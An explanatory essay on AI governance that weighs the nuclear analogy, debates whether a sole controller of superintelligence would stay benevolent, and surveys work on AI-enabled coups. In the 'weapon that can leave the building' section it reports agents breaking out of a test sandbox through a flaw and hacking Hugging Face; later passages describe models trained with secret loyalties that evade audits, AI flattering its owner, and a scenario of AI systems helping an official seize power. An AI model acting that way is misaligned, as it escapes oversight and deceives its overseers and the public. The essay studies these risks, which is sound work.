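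Daalder could reply that this is why governments should own AI, since a company that has to please its shareholders will always want to sell access, while a government could withhold it. One of his readers objected that a state can already control a company without buying it, by freezing the owner's bank accounts, but lacks the will to do so. The reader has a point about the state's power, but freezing the accounts would not teach any official how to run the models safely. Tooze also objects that states built the bomb, whereas AI grew out of private search and advertising businesses, so a government that wanted to own it would have to take it from people who know much more about it.

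### Does AI need its own Hiroshima?

In September 2026 the magazine Foreign Affairs published a broader criticism of the nuclear analogy, which Minval, an Azerbaijani news site, translated into Russian. The article argues that people who want to copy the nuclear order overrate it, because its success depended partly on international institutions and partly on luck. A copy of that system might have the same weaknesses without the same luck.

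A copy of the nuclear system would also face harder conditions with AI. The article notes that nuclear material is much easier for governments to count and track than the components of AI, that private companies build AI faster than states can regulate it, and that AI is spreading into almost every part of the economy. Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza”. Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea*, a Romanian account of the same article, adds that people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models. The article also considers a proposal from Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, to let only countries with good enough domestic regulation own powerful chips.

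The article's most distinctive point is about public support. In August 1945 everybody learned what an atomic bomb does to a city. Nothing comparable has happened with AI, so politicians have to ask voters to accept costly restrictions against a danger that still seems abstract. The article argues that waiting for such an event would be too dangerous.

A public disaster may not be enough to produce an agreement, and people may propose a good one without it, though a disaster would surely help a politician who had to win a vote. Hiroshima frightened people, but the Baruch Plan still failed the next year, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came only after another two decades and the Cuban missile crisis. The Franck Report had called for international control before anyone had exploded a bomb.

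In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that, as with nuclear weapons, governing AI within each country is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. A government that can't inspect its own companies would have little to offer a foreign inspector.

### A weapon that can leave the building

Unlike a warhead, an AI agent can leave the place where its owner put it. OpenAI learned this in July 2026. According to Gibbons, the company was testing tens of thousands of agents in a "sandbox", a closed computer system with no internet access, and had given them a task that the designers thought impossible. The agents set up an unauthorised message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided the work among teams. When they worked out that the information they needed was outside the sandbox, they used a flaw in the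 system to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get it.

OpenAI then found other escapes. Daalder reports that Anthropic checked its own records after hearing about the incident and discovered that its models had escaped a sealed test three times and attacked real companies' systems. Google and Meta have disclosed escapes too. None of these incidents did large-scale damage. The Hugging Face case shows that an AI developer can lose control of a model without anyone stealing it. It is not evidence that the agents sought power for its own sake, because they were pursuing the task they had been given.

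The case for state ownership is weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons, because ownership settles who is responsible for an AI system but doesn't make the system obey. Deterrence is also weaker, because a threat of retaliation can restrain a government but not an AI agent acting without the government's knowledge. The victim of an attack might retaliate against a government that had not ordered it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes the extreme case, in which a state builds a superintelligence to dominate other states and the superintelligence ends up dominating everyone, including that state.

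The risk that an AI could escape makes prohibition look better, since a system that nobody has built can't escape. It also makes having fewer developers look better, since each one could let its AI escape. But if the only developer's AI escapes and nobody else has a comparable system, nobody else may be able to stop it.

### Can a bad analogy still be useful?

Most of these critics treat the analogy as a template and show that it does not fit. Hatz replies that researchers mostly use the analogy for other things. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language work on AI and nuclear governance, then followed up the references. Hatz kept the 43 papers and reports that drew on a nuclear case or theory in some depth and made recommendations about AI.

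The 43 works fall into four groups. The first group examines early attempts to control nuclear technology in the 1940s. Hatz reports Toby Ord's conclusion that the main ideas would leak even under secrecy as tight as at the wartime Los Alamos laboratory, so an AI developer should not delay safety research in the hope of a long secret lead. The second group examines rivalry between states. Stafford and colleagues built a model in which spending on safety can raise the overall risk, because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. The third group considers international bodies and generally finds that an AI agency should not copy the IAEA outright. The fourth group draws lessons for domestic law from nuclear power regulation, for example that developers should have to prove a system is safe enough before using it.

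Across these groups, Hatz finds three uses of the analogy that do not require AI to be much like the bomb. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence, for describing how two situations differ, and warnings about what won't work. It also makes bold ideas respectable, since anyone who calls for an international monopoly on computing power can point out that serious people once proposed one for uranium.

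This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it gives little support to any of the four conclusions, because a warning that a policy won't work is useful to its opponents, and a respectable proposal can still be wrong. The 43 works are also a favourable sample. Hatz looked for authors who had found something to learn from the nuclear case and left out work that discussed the analogy without examining nuclear history closely, so it is unsurprising that they found it useful. Hatz also reports their doubts, and adds that AI changes so fast that which part of nuclear history is most relevant may change before researchers finish writing about it.

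Other defenders focus on how much harm AI could do. Chakravorti (2026) argues that people should compare AI with nuclear weapons rather than electricity or the Industrial Revolution, because it poses similar systemic risks, requires similar coordination, and has also combined brinkmanship with inadequate institutions in its early years. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, also finds that AI resembles nuclear technology in its possible consequences, but thinks that AI spreads so easily that treaties may be too slow to control it.

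AI may well be capable of as much harm as nuclear weapons. If so, governments have a reason to spend as much money and political effort on controlling AI as they did on controlling the bomb. They still can't assume that the same methods will work, because those methods depended on the bomb's needing rare material and large plants. Smallpox and nuclear war could each kill hundreds of millions of people, but counting missiles can help prevent only nuclear war.

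### From a few holders to one

If AI matched the bomb in every row of the table, the nuclear record would be a good argument for keeping AI from most countries and all private groups. It would still not show that one holder is safer than several, because several countries have had the bomb for all but four of the past eighty-one years. Daalder's precedent for state ownership is nine governments, each with its own weapons. An AI order modeled on it would have a handful of armed rivals, with the same false alarms and stalled disarmament talks.

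The two nuclear precedents for a single holder are much weaker. The international authority that the Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed was never built. The American monopoly ended because the United States could not find the Soviet project and would not fight a war to stop it. Rivals also tend to resist such arrangements. Hatz reports a warning by Boudreaux and colleagues that other countries cannot be expected to see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead.

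Amodei doesn't conclude that one body should hold the technology either. In the same essay he worries that neither governments nor companies can safely be fully trusted with such capable AI, and he wants checks on both. He proposes a coalition of sovereign democracies that other countries could join. But he compares a country with powerful AI to an army of Second World War marines, and a country three years behind it to an army of medieval swordsmen. The atomic bomb gave the United States no such superiority over the Soviet Union in 1948. Anyone who wants a single controller for AI therefore has to hope that the nuclear analogy fails on this point, and that a lead in AI would let its holder stop every rival, which the United States could never do with its nuclear monopoly.

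## Would a benevolent controller stay benevolent?

If a lead in AI let one holder stop every rival, that holder would be safer from overthrow than any ruler has ever been. People disagree about what such safety would do to a kind person. Lord Acton's familiar answer is that power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely. In 2026 two writers debated the question on an online forum. Seth Herd thinks truly secure power would make most people better. The other, who writes as cousin_it, expects it to be terrible for everybody else. They revised their statements about ten times over a month in response to each other's private drafts, and still disagreed when they published them.

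They agree that nobody should build a superintelligence that simply obeys its owner, but they disagree about whether one owner or many would be worse if somebody builds one anyway.

### Fear, greed and the secure ruler

Herd's longer essay, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (Herd, 2026), starts from the claim that most people wish others more good than harm. Herd accepts that powerful people have often behaved badly but mostly blames their circumstances. A king who lost his throne might also lose his life and his family, so he had good reason to strike first. A ruler with an obedient artificial superintelligence (ASI) and no rivals would have nobody to fear. He could make his subjects rich while giving up almost nothing, and he would have an honest adviser and perhaps centuries to think. Herd concludes that secure power "probably purifies" people who are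 decent to begin with but would not help a true sadist.

Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent. For the people most likely to gain control, he puts the chance that the new ruler would be truly horrible at 1 to 10 per cent. He says he is very uncertain and has found almost no other careful work on the subject.

It is easy to defend the claim that generosity would take only a small share of a ruler's resources. If output doubled every year for ten years, 1 per cent of it would be about ten times what the world produces now. cousin_it replies that having the means to be kind has never been enough, since rich societies tolerate a great deal of homelessness that they could easily prevent. A ruler with no use for people might also prefer to create new creatures that he liked better. If there were several such rulers, each would have to devote everything to competing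 with the others, so the ones who cared least about ordinary people would probably win.

Herd largely accepts the point about competition, which is why he thinks one ruler would be safer than several. But a sole ruler might still harm people for small gains. One reader of his essay objected that ordinary evil consists of hurting others for a little pleasure or profit, rarely out of sadism, and that the powerful have done this. Herd answered that profit would no longer matter to someone whose machines could make anything.

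Jean-Bédel Bokassa, who ruled the Central African Republic, is a difficult case for that answer. Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, recount that he crowned himself emperor in 1977 in a ceremony that cost the state about $30 million. He also had schoolchildren arrested and killed for protesting against compulsory uniforms made by his wife's company. He can't have needed the money. He may have minded the defiance more than the lost sales. Having a superintelligence would not remove a ruler's wish for respect.

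Another reader similarly argued that many people who are already physically safe still worry constantly about what others think, so a secure ruler might try to control culture to stay admired. Herd replied that the simplest way to be popular would be to give people what they want. He allowed that a ruler could instead use the machine to make everyone admire him, and thought that this need not be very harmful. Yet his essay calls direct control of people's thinking "pretty obviously evil". If someone who has thought hard about the subject can waver on that, a ruler who would enjoy the admiration might too.

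### Who tells the ruler the truth?

Herd attributes much of the suffering under dictators to ignorance. In 1959 the Communist Party chief in Ryazan, a Russian region, promised the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple the region's meat production. To do so he had so many animals slaughtered that production collapsed. Herd thinks Mao Zedong's campaign to exterminate sparrows, which ate grain but also insects, was a similar blunder. Honest advice from a superintelligence would prevent such disasters.

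Mao did call off the war on sparrows in 1960, after scientists had explained the problem. But the campaign was a small part of the Great Leap Forward, his attempt to industrialise China rapidly. He was badly informed about the rest of it, partly because he punished people who told him what was going wrong. In July 1959 his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote him a private letter criticising the policy. Mao circulated the letter, dismissed Peng and continued with the policy, and the famine killed tens of millions of people.

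A superintelligence need not flatter its owner for fear of dismissal, but the owner might still choose one that flatters. cousin_it thinks the owner would, because rulers have always wanted yes-men. His example is the American government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict what it does. The example fits loosely, since the demand was about what the AI would do, not whether it would tell officials the truth, and a ruler may want both obedience and honesty.

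Today's AI systems flatter their users, and Herd thinks this comes from how companies train them. But he argues that a machine able to outwit everyone would have to be very good at telling truth from fantasy, so it would flatter the ruler only if asked to. Herd thinks having to ask would make self-deception harder, because someone who tells a machine to soften its criticism will remember doing so.

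This argument addresses a machine that has fooled itself, but not one that flatters its owner knowingly, like a courtier who praises a king he knows is wrong. If training had rewarded a superintelligence for pleasing its owner, greater intelligence might make the flattery harder to notice. A ruler can also avoid bad news without asking for lies, for example by never asking how people in the northern provinces are doing. Herd concedes in a note that people tend to avoid anyone who raises painful questions, and that this will lead rulers to ask their machines for flattery. He hopes that wiser advice will partly make up for it.

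### When rulers need nobody

cousin_it thinks people's treatment depends mostly on how much power they have compared with their ruler. His main example is Leopold II, king of the Belgians from 1865 to 1909, who was good to Belgians and horrible to the Congolese. The comparison is a strong one because both peoples had the same ruler, so his character can't explain the difference.

History mostly supports this. In Belgium, Leopold could do little without ministers who answered to parliament. But the Congo was his personal possession from 1885 to 1908, and his agents forced villagers to collect rubber by taking hostages, flogging people and killing them. Nobody had counted the population beforehand, but many historians think it fell by millions, with disease causing a large share of the deaths. Calling Leopold "good to Belgians" is too generous, since troops shot strikers in Belgium in 1886,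 and he deserves little credit for restraint that the constitution forced on him. He lost the Congo after foreign campaigners exposed the abuses and the Belgian parliament took it over. Under a single world controller, there would be no foreign campaigners or outside parliament to step in.

Herd replies that Leopold wanted rubber, and that a ruler with robots would not need people to collect it. The same answer applies to cousin_it's other example, the Native Americans. American settlers had little use for their labour but wanted their land, while a ruler with galaxies to settle might let people keep their land.

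The Congo also complicates the popular explanation that rulers treat people well because they depend on them. Kings needed peasants to grow food and fill armies, and modern governments need skilled workers who pay taxes, but this dependence protects people only if they can refuse, leave or fight back. Leopold enslaved people in the Congo because he badly needed their labour. After the Black Death made workers scarce in the fourteenth century, wages eventually rose in England, while over the next few centuries landlords in much of eastern Europe tied peasants to the land.

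cousin_it's claim about India fits this version of the argument. He says that India had regular famines under British rule, and that they stopped instantly with independence in 1947. That is nearly right. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed two to three million people, and India has had nothing on that scale since, although some estimates put the deaths in the Maharashtra drought of the early 1970s above 100,000. But British India had also gone more than thirty years without so large a famine before 1943, so independence was a less sudden break than he suggests. The economist Amartya Sen gives much of the credit to elections and a free press, which make it hard for a government to ignore starving people. China was independent too, and had the worst famine of the century under Mao.

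Advanced AI could take away most of people's bargaining power. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people partly because they can't run without them. As machines replace workers, soldiers and officials, strikes and refusals lose their force, and institutions may drift away from what people want even if nobody seizes power or means any harm. Much of the pressure in their account comes from competition, since a company or country that keeps using people falls behind. A single controller would have no competitors, so it could resist that pressure, but its subjects couldn't make it do so.

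Some governments live largely on oil and need little from the population. Equatorial Guinea's ruling family has become extremely rich while much of the population has stayed poor. Qatar gives its citizens free health care and well-paid government jobs, which is roughly what Herd would predict of a ruler with more money than he can use. But most of Qatar's residents are foreign workers, who have far fewer rights. Qatar's rulers also have reasons to buy loyalty, since they have larger neighbours and relatives who might want the throne. A controller with a loyal machine army would not need to buy loyalty, so it would share its wealth only because it wanted to.

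### How well have dictators done?

Economists' studies of whether autocrats make their countries richer are the closest thing we have to a large body of data on benevolent rulers. A ruler who wanted everyone to prosper would usually want growth, but growth is a poor measure of benevolence because a country can get richer while its government tortures people.

Comparing growth under different leaders is difficult because leaders often lose power when the economy is doing badly. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. Such deaths have little to do with the state of the economy, so their timing is close to random. They compared growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after. Growth changed more than usual when autocrats died, but not detectably when democratic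 leaders did. In China, growth averaged 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent afterwards. Among autocrats, a leader one standard deviation better than average added about 2.1 percentage points to annual growth.

Jones and Olken also looked for the decline that Acton's remark implies. If power steadily made rulers worse, growth should have improved most after the deaths of those who had ruled longest. They found no such pattern. The result doesn't support Herd either, because if years in power made rulers better, growth should have suffered most after those same deaths. With only 57 deaths and very erratic growth rates, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

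Rizio and Skali asked how often autocrats do unusually well, using data from 133 countries between 1858 and 2010. Under their statistical test, luck alone would make 2.5 per cent of autocrats look good for growth and another 2.5 per cent look bad. They found that 3.3 per cent looked good, which could be luck, and 6.8 per cent looked bad, which is too many to be luck alone. Growth seems to have been strong already when the successful autocrats took over, but it fell when the bad ones took power. The test counts the effects of everything that happens during a reign as the ruler's, including droughts and foreign wars, so some of the 6.8 per cent may have been unlucky.

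People may believe in benevolent autocrats because the successes are easy to remember. Easterly (2011), in *Benevolent Autocrats*, points out that many of the fastest-growing countries have had autocratic rulers, including China, Singapore and South Korea, and that people wrongly infer from this that autocrats tend to deliver fast growth. Suppose eight of 80 autocracies and one of 20 democracies boom. Autocrats then rule eight of the nine booming countries, but nine in ten autocracies don't boom. Easterly also found that growth varied much more within a leader's time in office than between leaders, which is hard to explain if growth depends mainly on the leader's quality.

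It is also hard to tell which rulers were good. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated how much 650 leaders who had served at least three years contributed to economic growth, and could distinguish only about 45 of those contributions from zero. Assuming that all leaders were equally good gave smaller errors than judging each by the average growth rate during their tenure. Past success would therefore provide very little basis for choosing a controller.

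Herd's theory is about security, and a few scholars have asked whether more secure dictators rule better. The economist Mancur Olson argued that they do, comparing a dictator who expects to stay to a bandit who settles down and lets his victims prosper so he can take more from them later. Easterly reports Stephen Haber's objection that many long-lived autocrats have seized property on a large scale. Timothy Besley and Masayuki Kudamatsu, whose model Rizio and Skali describe, come close to the opposite of Olson's view. They argue that autocracies do well when a powerful group can still remove the ruler, because an insecure ruler has to perform well to keep the job.

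### Power in the laboratory

Psychologists can assign power at random, which never happens in history, but only in very small amounts. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) gave some people control over how much real money they and their followers received. Leaders could pay themselves more by making choices that left the group as a whole with less. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders with more followers or more freedom to choose were more corrupt. The second experiment followed the behaviour of 240 participants over time. Honest people at first made fewer selfish decisions, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

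That weakens the hope that a good person will stay good, but the wider evidence is mixed. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people, and found that a temporary feeling of power had no significant overall effect on how inclined people were to help, give or cooperate.

Zhu and colleagues did find a large difference depending on whether anyone was watching. When others could see what people did, power made them more generous, by about three quarters of a standard deviation. When nobody could see, power seemed to make them less generous, by a bit over a third of a standard deviation. If this is right, powerful people are kind partly to protect their reputation, and a ruler who doesn't need a reputation might stop being kind. But the drop in generosity could be due to chance, and it rests on only 13 results.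 For five of those, their published table gives an estimate outside its own margin of error, so the data probably contain mistakes.

Herd's idea that fear causes the harm has some support. *Power and aggression*, a review, notes that many studies find no direct link between power and aggression, and that people are more likely to be aggressive when they lack control or feel disadvantaged. Research described in the University of Kent's *Power corrupts but can also ennoble the same person* found that power over other people went with aggression and exploitation, while control over one's own life went with the opposite. A ruler with a superintelligence would have as much of both as anyone could, and the research doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

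Many of these findings may also fail to replicate. *Replication of Study 1 in “Differentiating Social and Personal Power”* repeated a 2009 experiment with 295 people instead of the original 113. One of the two main effects disappeared, and the other replicated only partly and was much smaller. *When those who know do share* ran five experiments with 1,305 people and found that power did not make them withhold useful information from their group. One explanation is that researchers often try to make people feel powerful by asking them to recall a time when they had power. Lammers and colleagues found that this works better on people who can easily think of an example. Results from students who struggle to think of one are weak evidence of how a world ruler would behave.

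### No ruler has ever been this safe

Every ruler has had to worry about death, and nearly all have had to worry about betrayal by their own guards. Herd therefore argues that the record of tyrants is weak evidence of how a ruler with nothing to fear would behave. He is right that the record can't refute him. Every powerful person in it was also vulnerable, so it is hard to separate the effects of power from the effects of fear.

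But that also leaves Herd without an example of the improvement he predicts. The closest evidence comes from comparing more and less secure rulers, and it doesn't help him much. By 1937 Joseph Stalin had defeated every serious rival in the Communist Party and was far safer than he had been ten years earlier. Over the next two years his secret police shot nearly 700,000 people. Herd could fairly answer that Stalin still feared plots and a war with Germany. If so, the improvement depends on how safe a ruler feels, and a suspicious man with a superintelligence may still feel unsafe. Herd suggests that he could ask the machine how to become happy, but that would only help if he trusted the answer.

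People who owned other people came closer to absolute power, but only over a small domain. Herd concludes that Russian nobles mistreated their serfs mainly for money and seldom out of cruelty, though he admits that everything he knows about serfdom comes from asking two AI models. In 1768 a court found that one exception, the noblewoman Darya Saltykova, had killed 38 of her serfs. Officials had ignored complaints about her for years, until two serfs got a petition to Catherine the Great. Herd may be right that such people were rare, but Catherine could stop Saltykova only because Catherine was more powerful, and nobody would be more powerful than a single controller.

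The lack of a precedent weakens cousin_it's case too. Leopold and Mao had rivals, limited wealth and human officials, so their crimes don't show what a ruler without those pressures would do. Still, ordinary decency clearly isn't enough to restrain people under pressure, and a new controller would probably have faced a lot of it while gaining power. Herd accepts that the transition could be rough. With so little evidence about what would follow, 90 per cent seems too high even for the bottom of his range.

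### A mistake that nobody is left to correct

A controller could stay benevolent and still do terrible harm by being wrong. Until the 1980s, many surgeons operated on newborn babies with little or no pain relief because they thought that newborns hardly felt pain and that anaesthetics might kill them. In 1985 surgeons in Washington operated on a premature baby, Jeffrey Lawson, after giving him a drug that paralysed him but did nothing for the pain. He died some weeks later. His mother found out and told the newspapers, and in 1987 K. J. S. Anand and his colleagues published a trial in which babies given strong pain relief during surgery had fewer complications. Hospitals then changed their practice.

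The surgeons changed their practice because a mother complained, newspapers printed her complaint and researchers elsewhere were free to test what most doctors believed. The surgeons had not been cruel or afraid, and making them more secure would not have helped.

Herd includes this kind of error in his list of risks, with the example of a basically good ruler who never recognises that some AI systems can suffer. Suppose such a ruler has a trillion digital workers and is sure that they feel nothing, even though his adviser tells him that no known test can settle the question. If he decides against the workers, no other country will show that they can be treated better. His subjects may argue with him, but they can't vote him out, and the workers can't strike. A sincere ruler may also be harder to argue with than a greedy one, because he thinks he is already doing the right thing. cousin_it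 gives the example of a ruler who imposes conversion therapy on gay people for what he believes is their own good.

Herd expects that most people, given enough time to think, would end up wanting others to be free and happy while keeping plenty for themselves. One commenter replied that a Christian might just as easily find it incredible that anyone could live forever without trying God. The machine adviser's own outlook could also matter a great deal, since it might truthfully tell a ruler that he would be happier as a Confucian. The same commenter doubted that comfortable people think very hard about morality, and compared the ruler to a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and never has to grow up. People often improve because something has gone wrong in their lives, and this ruler could make sure that nothing ever went wrong in his.

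Time also gives a ruler more chances to make a mistake permanent. Let g be the chance in any year that he rethinks his views and corrects them, and b the chance that he puts them beyond correction, for example by telling the machine never to let anyone question his faith. If only one of these can happen, and whichever comes first is final, the chance that he corrects himself is

g / (g + b).

If g is 1 per cent and b is half a per cent, he has a two in three chance of getting it right. If both are ten times smaller, the chance is still two in three. Waiting makes it more certain that something will happen, but it doesn't improve his odds of getting it right.

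Herd thinks b is small, because a ruler who binds himself gives up some of his freedom. That is a good reason to expect few rulers to knowingly give up the ability to change their minds. But a ruler might not think of it as binding himself. He could ask the machine to cure his doubts, as people now take pills to help them sleep, and afterwards he would see no reason to undo it. Some people would be much more likely than others to ask for that, so the chance of it happening depends a lot on who gets the power.

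## How likely is it that the wrong people would end up in control?

A bad controller could gain power in three ways. A malevolent person could win control at the outset. Somebody could take control from a good controller, by force or by stealth. Or a good controller could die or retire and be succeeded by somebody worse. Each risk needs different precautions. Screening the candidates does not stop a later coup, which takes something like a loyal guard, and even a loyal guard does not prevent a bad succession.

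### Who wins a contest for power?

Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that malevolent people often rise to power, and that advanced technology could let one of them do permanent harm. They describe malevolence using four personality traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellian people manipulate and deceive others for their own gain and care little about morality. Narcissists overestimate their own importance and need a lot of admiration. Psychopaths are bold, callous and impulsive, and feel little guilt. Sadists enjoy hurting people. Someone with one of these traits is more likely to have the others, and some psychologists think a single "Dark Factor" underlies them all.

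Most people have these traits to a small degree. They flatter the boss, or enjoy seeing a politician they dislike trip on the stairs. Althaus and Baumann reserve the word "malevolent" for the few who would, for example, enjoy watching torture or kill old friends to strengthen their own position. Their definition is slightly wider than the one used so far, because it can include a pure narcissist, who might treat everyone very well as long as the admiration continued.

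The traits are hard to measure. Psychologists mostly use interviews and questionnaires, and a clever liar can give the right answers to both. A widely used checklist for psychopathy has 20 items in two groups. One group covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulation and lack of guilt, and the other covers impulsiveness, angry reactions and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people score high on the first group and low on the second. Such people are cruel but patient. They tend to stay out of prison, where researchers find most of the psychopaths they study, so psychologists know the least about them.

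There are two reasons to expect malevolent people to do well in a struggle for power. They tend to want power more, so they are more likely to compete for it, and they will do things their rivals won't. In a revolution or a lawless state, anyone who is reluctant to betray or murder colleagues is at a considerable disadvantage. Althaus and Baumann cite studies of business, military and political leaders, but say only that malevolent people "might" be overrepresented among such leaders.

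Let m be the share of malevolent people in the population, and k the number of times likelier a malevolent person is than anyone else to reach the top. The chance that the winner is malevolent is then

km / (km + 1 − m).

If 1 per cent of people are malevolent and each is ten times likelier to win control than anyone else, the chance that a malevolent person wins is about 9 per cent. If each is a hundred times likelier, the chance is about 50 per cent. Nobody has measured this advantage for any national contest, let alone for a contest to control the world, but it would probably be larger in a violent scramble than in an orderly election.

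### What the tyrants of the past can show

Althaus and Baumann rely mainly on history to show that such people do reach the top. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Others include Saddam Hussein, Mussolini, Kim Il-sung, Kim Jong-il, Duvalier, Ceauşescu and Pol Pot. Stalin gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims. Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire and their deaths filmed. Most of these dictators also spent enormous sums on getting people to worship them.

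The list shows that malevolent people can gain power, but not how often they do, because it leaves out rulers whom nobody remembers as monsters. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge several other problems. Researchers can't give personality tests to dead dictators. Historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in a ruler who killed millions than in other rulers. Holding power may also have caused some of the cruelty.

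Althaus and Baumann think ideology has plausibly mattered more than personality, but they point out that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did far less harm. Khrushchev had helped to run the purges in Moscow and Ukraine under Stalin, yet he behaved much better once Stalin was gone. This is only suggestive, because he also governed a richer country in calmer times.

Some autocrats seem to have been fairly benevolent. Althaus and Baumann name Atatürk, Lee Kuan Yew, Gorbachev, Juan Carlos I of Spain and Marcus Aurelius. The names are debatable (Atatürk's army killed many thousands of Kurds at Dersim in the late 1930s), but the worst candidate clearly doesn't always win power.

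### Don't people give power to those they trust?

Most leaders need other people to choose them, and people prefer honest leaders. A candidate known for cruelty should therefore lose more often than we would expect from the struggle for power alone. Althaus and Baumann partly agree. They think democracies plausibly select more trustworthy and benevolent leaders, and they note that voters value honesty.

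People can only choose someone who seems trustworthy, and that person may not be. In 1924, after Lenin's death, leading Communists read a letter in which he had recommended removing Stalin as general secretary of the party. Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev helped Stalin keep the post, largely because they were more afraid of Leon Trotsky, and in 1936 Stalin had them both shot. Foreign leaders misjudged Stalin too. Churchill said that Neville Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, and added, "I don't think that I am wrong about Stalin." Truman also believed that Stalin would keep his agreements, although politicians sometimes say such things to hold an alliance together.

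Some voters also like a ruthless leader. Experts give politicians with autocratic tendencies higher scores for dark traits than other politicians, and many of those politicians won a majority of the votes. (The experts may have marked down people they disliked.)

A good test for malevolence would help a great deal. Suppose that 9 per cent of the finalists for the job of controller are malevolent, and a test catches nine in ten of them while wrongly rejecting one in ten of the others. Only about 1 per cent of those who pass will be malevolent. But malevolent people who have fooled their colleagues for thirty years are also the most likely to pass the test. If it catches only one in ten of the malevolent finalists, it rejects both groups at the same rate, and 9 per cent of those who pass will still be malevolent.

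Democracies can live with mistakes like these because voters can choose someone else a few years later. A permanent controller would be chosen only once, so a method that works tolerably well for choosing presidents may be much too unreliable for that choice.

### Worse heirs

Ruthlessness is no advantage when nobody has to compete for power. Althaus and Baumann say that rulers who inherit power, or get it in a lottery, are as likely to be malevolent as the population at large. This is right about lotteries, but it underestimates the risk from hereditary rulers. The founder of a dynasty has often won a violent contest, and the founder's heirs may inherit the traits that helped win it, since Althaus and Baumann attribute roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the variation in adult personality to genes. Their list of malevolent dictators includes both Kim Il-sung and Kim Jong-il, the son who inherited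 North Korea from him.

Good rulers can also have bad heirs. Marcus Aurelius left the Roman Empire to his son Commodus, who had senators killed on suspicion and fought in the arena until conspirators had him strangled in 192.

Even a small risk at each succession adds up. If each new controller has a 1 per cent chance of being malevolent, there is about a 10 per cent chance that at least one of the first ten will be. At 9 per cent each, the chance is about 60 per cent. Rome could get rid of Commodus, but a malevolent controller with a loyal machine army might never be replaced. A founder could avoid the risks of succession by leaving power to an AI system with fixed aims, but then the outcome would depend entirely on the founder.

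### Coups without plotters

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how someone might take control from a legitimate government. Soldiers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but hardly ever in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be as well. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think AI could weaken this protection in three ways.

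The most obvious danger is that a leader could have an AI workforce that is loyal to nobody else. Leaders now depend on people who can refuse orders. *extreme power concentration a map and research directions*, an essay by the research group EuroSafeAI, explains that political scientists treat a coup as a coordination problem, in which each officer has to guess what the others will do. Civil servants can also delay, and anybody can warn the newspapers. Romania's soldiers refused in 1989, when they stopped shooting at the crowds. A robot army that obeyed one person would remove that check.

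A parliament might accidentally buy an army that could help a head of state seize power. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military facing a dangerous rival hurries to replace its soldiers with robots. The designers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but don't make clear which comes first, so the robots sometimes obey the head of state's illegal orders. A head of state plotting a coup wouldn't need the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other units stayed out.

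The second danger is an AI system with a hidden loyalty. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines this as a model that someone has deliberately made to advance a particular person's or group's interests without disclosing it. The model might act only when it meets a certain trigger, or might look for opportunities all the time. Buyers and the public rely on inspection to find out what they are getting, and inspection would not reveal a hidden loyalty, so they could not object to it as they could to a model that openly favoured the president.

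At present, the head of an AI company who wanted to make its systems secretly loyal to him would need help from skilled engineers, any of whom could tell the board. If AI systems did the engineering, there might be no person involved who could report it. Each generation of systems could also pass the loyalty on to the next, so it could be in place years before the army bought any of them.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-weight models can already be trained to have simple hidden loyalties that escape some audits limited to a model's inputs and outputs. The paper also mentions a model in public use that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That is worrying, but it counts as a hidden loyalty only if somebody intended it, and the behavior alone doesn't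 show intent.

The third danger is that a few people could have much stronger AI than everybody else. If many groups had equally good systems, they could watch one another, spot hidden loyalties and resist an attack. Exclusive access would remove this check. Forethought expects fewer projects to have the best AI as costs rise and governments merge projects. It also expects fewer people within each project to have access, as AI replaces the researchers who now need to use the best models. Companies already use some models internally for months before releasing them. Cotra (2026) notes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another. But if AI starts to speed up its own development, a lead of a few months could become enormous.

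Supporters of controlled distribution face an awkward problem, because the more dangerous a capability is, the fewer people should have it, but the more it would help those few carry out a coup. A chief executive who persuades the board to restrict a hacking model to six trusted people might want to protect the public, or might want to secure access for themselves.

The three dangers also reinforce one another. In a Forethought scenario set in 2030, the American government puts all advanced AI development under a single official, Dr Nathan Reeves, who gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He begins to fear that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, so he has his systems build a hidden loyalty to him into all their successors. Nobody outside has AI good enough to detect it. When the president later tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves,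 who might well consider himself benevolent throughout, orders combat robots to surround the White House and takes over the country.

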